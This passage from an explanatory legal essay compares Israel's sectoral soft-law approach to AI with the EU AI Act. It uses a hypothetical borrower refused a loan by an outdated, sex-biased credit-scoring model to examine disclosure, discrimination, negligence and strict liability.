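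The regulators have moved cautiously since the report. In the Bank of Israel's *Use of AI* (2026), published in Hebrew in May, the bank supervisor describes a survey of how well banks govern their AI. Of the banks' roughly 70 generative AI applications in January 2026, 63 per cent supported internal processes, 20 per cent gave customers information or service, and the rest were tools for employees. The banks rated themselves in seven areas, including strategy, data and governance, and their average scores ranged from 2.33 to 2.74 out of 5. The supervisor considered this adequate for such an early stage, but expects better controls as use grows and may update or extend the rules.

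Those figures provide little evidence of how fairly banks treat borrowers, because the banks assessed themselves and the count covers generative AI, not the other statistical models banks have long used for credit. Still, the survey made banks examine their own controls and showed the supervisor where to look next.

The securities regulator already requires licensed advisers to understand the algorithms they use and to take full responsibility for any damage. It has proposed making automated trading advice easier to offer. Barnea Jaffa Lande reports that a draft amendment, open for comment until 4 February 2026, would let an adviser give customers access through a single provider, even one the adviser owns. That may make advice cheaper, but it would also give advisers more reason to steer customers towards their own business.

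Israel still had no comprehensive AI law in May 2026, according to the Bank of Israel. Soft law continues to appear, both in finance and outside it. In July, for example, the Haifa Chamber of Commerce's website carried recommendations in Hebrew to the public on the privacy risks of personal AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf.

### The arguments for each model

Speed is the best argument for Israel's approach. Its bank supervisor had binding controls on AI models in August 2024, more than three years before the EU's high-risk rules for credit scoring are due to apply. The EU wrote its law before the technical standards were ready and then had to postpone it. A supervisor can also revise a directive without asking parliament. The financial team found that some policy papers on AI had quickly lost relevance as language models improved, and the same could happen to a detailed statute.

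Expertise is another advantage, though the EU shares some of it by having financial supervisors handle enforcement. An Israeli regulator can also adapt the rules themselves to its field, and learn from a pilot before it imposes a duty on everyone. Small companies gain most from this, because start-ups often cannot afford the compliance department that a large bank can.

But finance is an unusually easy case for sectoral regulation. Banks need a licence and are used to inspections, and their supervisors have real powers. No comparable authority licenses employers. If a company screens job applicants with biased software, Israeli discrimination law still applies, but an applicant may never learn enough to bring a claim. The EU lists recruitment software as high-risk, so the company that makes it will have to examine its data for bias even if nobody complains. Horizontal regulation is most useful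 in fields like this, where no strong regulator exists.

Sectoral regulators can also disagree. The financial team recommended giving companies wider access to anonymous data, including data from the national credit database, so that smaller firms could develop AI and compete. The Bank of Israel objected. Such disagreements can be useful, because the body responsible for the database may see risks that a competition regulator overlooks. But the proposed coordination centre would have no power to settle them.

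Enforcement is uncertain under both models. IAPP expects foreign customers' contracts to influence Israeli AI companies more than the government's policy does. Those contracts could work for exporters, but they give little protection to Israelis dealing with a company that sells only in Israel. The EU AI Act provides for large fines, but its high-risk rules on credit scoring do not apply until December 2027, so nobody has enforced them yet. The Act also relies on companies to check their own systems, which could let problems through.

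The Israel Tech Policy Institute accepts soft law as workable while the technology is changing quickly, but not as a long-term approach. It wants Israel to move towards legislation that protects people and supports research. The case for legislation is strongest where a decision can seriously harm someone and no regulator has both the power and the staff to prevent it. A short Israeli law could set minimum duties for such decisions and leave the details to sectoral regulators. Israel would give up some flexibility, but exporters would lose little if the duties matched the EU's.

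### Which comes closer to data disclosure?

The text of the EU AI Act is closer to Kozlovski's 2019 proposal than Israel's policy is. The Act imposes legal duties to examine data for bias, and it covers public agencies. Two of his three examples involved the public sector, which Israel's policy leaves to separate work within the government. Kozlovski is not on record as choosing either model, and we cannot tell from his 2019 proposal which he would prefer today.

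Under the EU Act, software that helps authorities predict reoffending would normally be high-risk, and the Act would ban it if it relied only on a personality profile. Credit scoring is high-risk too. A tool like Allegheny's is harder to classify, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers eligibility for public benefits and services but does not mention child protection. So a horizontal law can also leave gaps if it depends on a fixed list of uses.

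Neither Israel's policy nor the EU AI Act would give the public the data behind an algorithm. Under the Act, regulators can demand a company's documentation and its customers receive instructions for using the system, but the people the system scores have no general right to see either. The EU database will describe high-risk systems without publishing their training data, and the entries for policing will be closed to the public. The Act does give people a right to an explanation of some decisions, whereas Israel's transparency principle only recommends explanations.

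Privacy law fills part of the gap. Both Israel and the EU generally let people see the personal data an organisation holds about them and ask for corrections. This could help a borrower whose file contains a mistake, but not someone trying to show that a scoring system wrongly rejects women more often than men. The EU Act does not make companies publish the scores and outcomes a journalist would need to repeat ProPublica's test of COMPAS.

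## A refused loan: who answers for an algorithm's mistake

CTech's report of Kozlovski's 2019 talk does not cover whom people should sue over a faulty algorithm, or under what legal rule. The answers are not obvious when one company builds a scoring system and another relies on it, as a hypothetical case shows.

Noa, an Israeli engineer, asks her bank for 200,000 shekels over five years to renovate her flat. The bank buys credit scores from a supplier and lends to people who score at least 600. Noa scores 585, so the bank turns her down. The supplier built its model from loans made in the 1990s, when many women who stopped work to have a child went back part-time or not at all. The model does not record anyone's sex, but it deducts 30 points for a gap of more than a year in a person's salary. Noa took 14 months off after having her daughter and has worked full-time for the four years since.

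### Learning about the score and getting the data

The bank has to tell Noa that it has refused her. It has no general duty to tell her that it used an algorithm, according to a Legal 500 guide to Israeli AI law by practising lawyers. The guide notes narrower rules, such as a Supreme Court ruling that companies must be open with consumers who deal with a chatbot. In December 2025, the government team on AI in finance recommended that firms tell customers when they use AI, at least while the technology is new. Noa may assume that the bank refused her because she earns too little. Data disclosure would probably help her most at this point, because she can't sue over a score she doesn't know about.

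If she does suspect a score, she can use the Credit Data Law to order a report of what the national credit database holds about her, and the Protection of Privacy Law to ask to see the personal information in the bank's databases. The score should count as personal information, since the government team assumes that existing privacy law covers what an AI system produces about a particular person. But neither law entitles her to the supplier's old loan records, so she cannot see that the model dates from the 1990s. A judge could order the bank to disclose relevant documents once she sues, but she needs some grounds for suing first.

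Israeli law already imposes something close to Kozlovski's duty in one field, insurance. An insurer that refuses to cover a disabled person, or treats them differently, must give written reasons with a summary of the data behind the decision. Parliament could extend that rule to lenders.

### Correcting an inference

The bank's file correctly shows that Noa took 14 months off. The mistake is the inference that she is therefore less likely to repay. If the file wrongly showed a missed payment, she could ask for a correction and go to court if the bank refused, but a right to correct facts does not clearly extend to a prediction.

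Disclosure alone would let Noa see the bad inference but would not oblige anyone to drop it. The government team proposed a rule that, for high-risk decisions, a firm could draw only reasonable inferences about a person, judged by whether they are acceptable, relevant and reliable. An assumption about working mothers that nobody has tested since the 1990s would probably fail on reliability alone.

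### Proving discrimination

Israel's main law against discrimination by private businesses dates from 2000 and expressly covers banking and credit. It bans discrimination on grounds that include sex and parenthood. If the supplier is a licensed credit bureau, the Credit Data Law also forbids it to use a customer's sex or family status in its statistical model.

The supplier will answer that its model contains neither. But a gap in salary can stand in for motherhood, just as a college can stand in for race. The government team cites an American study that found that student borrowers with identical finances paid different interest rates depending on where they had studied. Israeli courts have sometimes treated a neutral rule as discriminatory because of its results. The team took no position on whether to adopt that doctrine generally, because it would affect much more than finance.

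If Noa shows that the bank refused her but did not refuse someone outside her group in the same circumstances, the bank has to prove that it did not discriminate. Such a person is hard to find, because a man with a 14-month gap would have lost the same 30 points, and the bank will say that a man without a gap was in different circumstances. She needs figures for the whole group, showing how many women and men lose the points and whether people with gaps still default more often. Disclosure of the scores and outcomes would provide these figures, as long as the bank or supplier records each customer's sex.

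The bank also has a defence, because the law allows distinctions that the nature of a service requires, and a lender has to estimate who will repay. The strength of that defence depends heavily on the age of the data. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon, in the Hebrew article *Human Discrimination versus Algorithmic Discrimination*, separate stereotypical discrimination, which rests on false generalisations, from statistical discrimination, which rests on accurate ones. The assumption about Noa may have been accurate in the 1990s but is false now, so the bank can hardly say that lending requires it. If people with career gaps still defaulted more often, fresh data would produce much the same deduction and her claim would be weaker. Kozlovski's complaint about outdated assumptions therefore describes the kind of case that is easier for the applicant.

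Kricheli-Katz and Matalon think algorithms may reduce discrimination that comes from personal dislike or stereotypes, but cannot avoid statistical discrimination, because they work by generalising. The two scholars would keep the present law for human decisions and judge algorithms by their effects on different groups. Noa would then not have to find a matching man, but someone would have to decide how large a gap between women and men is acceptable, and who should pay for reducing it.

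### Proving negligence

Noa could also sue the bank or the supplier for negligence. She would have to show that it owed her a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so and thereby caused her loss.

Her case against the bank is reasonable. Israeli courts stress the power that banks have over customers, and the bank supervisor already requires banks to validate their models. If the bank never asked how old the supplier's loans were, it would struggle to show that it had been careful. She could also cite a Supreme Court ruling of March 2026 involving Ramat Gan's municipality. According to Legal 500's summary, relying blindly on AI without human checking can amount to professional negligence or a flaw in an administrative decision. A bank is not a municipality, but Israeli judges have more than once suggested that banks are partly public bodies with duties of fairness and equality. The ruling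 would help her most if a loan officer had approved the refusal without looking at her file.

The bank cannot avoid responsibility by telling her to sue the supplier. Under the supervisor's rules, a bank that outsources an activity keeps its legal duties, including those to customers, although its contract with the supplier may let it recover the money afterwards. The government team would also generally bar financial firms from limiting their liability for services they provide through AI.

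A claim against the supplier is harder because Noa has no contract with it and her loss is purely financial. She would argue that the supplier knew its scores would decide loans. If a court found both companies negligent, each would be liable to her for the full amount. The court would then divide the cost between them, mainly by how much each was to blame and how much each contributed to the loss.

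### From the error to a loss

Without the deduction, Noa would have scored 615 and passed. If she had scored 540, correcting the error would have raised her score only to 570, and the bank would still have refused her. To prove that the error caused the refusal, she needs to know how many points it took off her score and what the bank's threshold was. The raw data would not be enough, because someone has to run the model again without the deduction, or at least tell her how much weight the gap carried. If the duty were only to disclose data, she would need an expert to reconstruct the calculation.

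Then she has to show what the refusal cost. Suppose the bank would have charged 6 per cent a year and she borrows from another lender at 9 per cent. Over five years of equal monthly payments, she pays about 17,000 shekels more. If nobody lends to her, she keeps her old kitchen but has no obvious financial loss. The discrimination law partly solves this by letting a court award up to 50,000 shekels, adjusted for inflation, without proof of damage. In a negligence claim, she would have to prove damage. Israel's product liability law doesn't help her because it covers only bodily injury.

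Few people would pay a lawyer and a statistician to challenge a bank over 17,000 shekels. The Class Actions Law lets many people sue together, and it covers both discrimination in services and disputes between a bank and a customer who never concluded a deal. If 1,000 women each lost as much as Noa, the claim would be worth 17 million shekels. But in a class action, a court generally cannot award compensation without proof of damage, so the women would give up the easiest part of the individual claim. Disclosure would be especially valuable here because the bank's records would identify the people with the strongest claims. These are the people who lost the 30 points and scored between 570 and 599, since they would have passed without the deduction.

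The lawyer Vered Zlaikha argues in *Regardless of AI regulation* that existing law already exposes both the suppliers of AI systems and the organisations that use them to legal risk. In one of her American examples, the Federal Trade Commission used ordinary consumer law to take action against a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, when it was 53 per cent accurate in tests. In another, a Minnesota judge let policyholders continue a case against a health insurer that they accuse of leaving decisions on their claims to an AI tool.

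Zlaikha's firm advises companies on these risks, but the point seems right. Noa has at least two plausible claims under laws that predate modern AI. The American cases also show why she might lose. A federal agency brought the first, and the policyholders in the second had contracts to rely on, whereas Noa has only a refusal. She could invoke the Israeli duty to negotiate contracts in good faith, but she would need the same evidence.

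### The same refusal in the EU

Noa would find it easier to get an explanation if she lived in Germany. Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, and can usually demand that a human review the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling rejected credit bureaus' argument that they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision.

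In February 2025 the court went further in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data, and that handing over a formula was not enough. An explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, and Noa needs that information to prove causation. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

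Two newer laws add to this. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. Where other EU law gives no such right, Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people learn what part a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Because Article 86 depends on the postponed high-risk rules, borrowers probably cannot rely on it before December 2027. None of these rules would give Noa the supplier's old loan records.

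Noa is less certain to win compensation. EU law bans sex discrimination in services and shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination. The GDPR also allows compensation for financial and emotional harm, and a company that has broken its rules avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible for the damage. Noa would still have to show that using the score broke the GDPR or discriminated against her, and that this harmed her.

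The new Product Liability Directive would not cover Noa's 17,000 shekels of extra interest. It applies to products, expressly including software and AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it imposes strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. But the directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Under its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

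The proposed AI Liability Directive would have suited her case better. The European Commission published it in September 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. In Europe, Noa would therefore have strong rights to an explanation, but would mostly depend on national law and the GDPR for compensation.

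### Negligence or strict liability

A negligence rule encourages banks to take care, because a bank that tests and updates its model has a defence, while one that does nothing has to pay. The rule's weakness is that the injured person has to prove carelessness without being able to examine the system, which even its developer may not fully understand.

In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2019), the Israeli legal scholar Omri Rachum-Twaig considers the problem for robots that run on AI. In his view, negligence, strict liability and the compulsory no-fault insurance that Israel uses for road accidents are all inadequate. Robots lack legal personhood, and people cannot reliably predict or explain what they do. He proposes supplementing the existing rules with fixed levels of care, such as duties to monitor a robot, build in an emergency brake, and keep supporting and patching it. A court would presume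 negligence if a company failed to meet them, and otherwise only the ordinary law would apply.

The duties to monitor and update fit Noa's case well, though a credit score needs no emergency brake. The supplier had apparently not checked in decades whether salary gaps still predicted default. Under a rule like Rachum-Twaig's, Noa could prove that omission, and the supplier would then have to justify it. Somebody would have to write the duties and keep them current, though the banking supervisor has already done much of this for banks.

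Anat Lior, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Tort Law*, has argued for strict liability. Another of Lior's articles, *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), compares an AI system to an agent working for someone else. An employer pays for the wrongs that employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and on this view whoever uses an AI system should answer for it in the same way. The analogy is appealing in Noa's case, because if a loan officer had refused her on the assumption that mothers don't go back to work, the bank could not have escaped liability by saying that it had hired the officer carefully.

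But an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and it is hard to say what counts as wrong for a prediction. If a bank refuses 100 people because each has a 20 per cent chance of defaulting, about 80 of them would have repaid. The bank was in a sense mistaken about those 80, but the score may have been sound. If the bank had to compensate them all, it would either stop using scores or charge every borrower more. Strict liability therefore needs a test for a defective score, such as whether the data were out of date or nobody had checked the results for bias. A judge would ask much the same questions about negligence. Strict liability works better when a delivery robot knocks someone down, because everyone can see that something went wrong.

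Another question is whether the developer or the user of the system should be liable. The government team points out that the developer knows the system best but may not control how others use it or what data they feed into it. The business that uses the system chose it and can monitor it, while customers can hardly check anything. Making the system itself liable would not work, because software has no money. For loans, it makes sense for the bank to be liable to the customer and then recover what it can from the supplier. The bank might have to bear much of that risk itself, since Legal 500 describes AI insurance in Israel as only partial, mostly through extended cyber and professional liability policies.

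Presumed negligence seems the best rule for a case like Noa's. If the bank withheld the data, or could not show that anyone had tested the score recently, it would have to prove that the refusal was sound. A careful bank could do that from its own records, and Noa would no longer have to prove what went wrong inside a model she has never seen.
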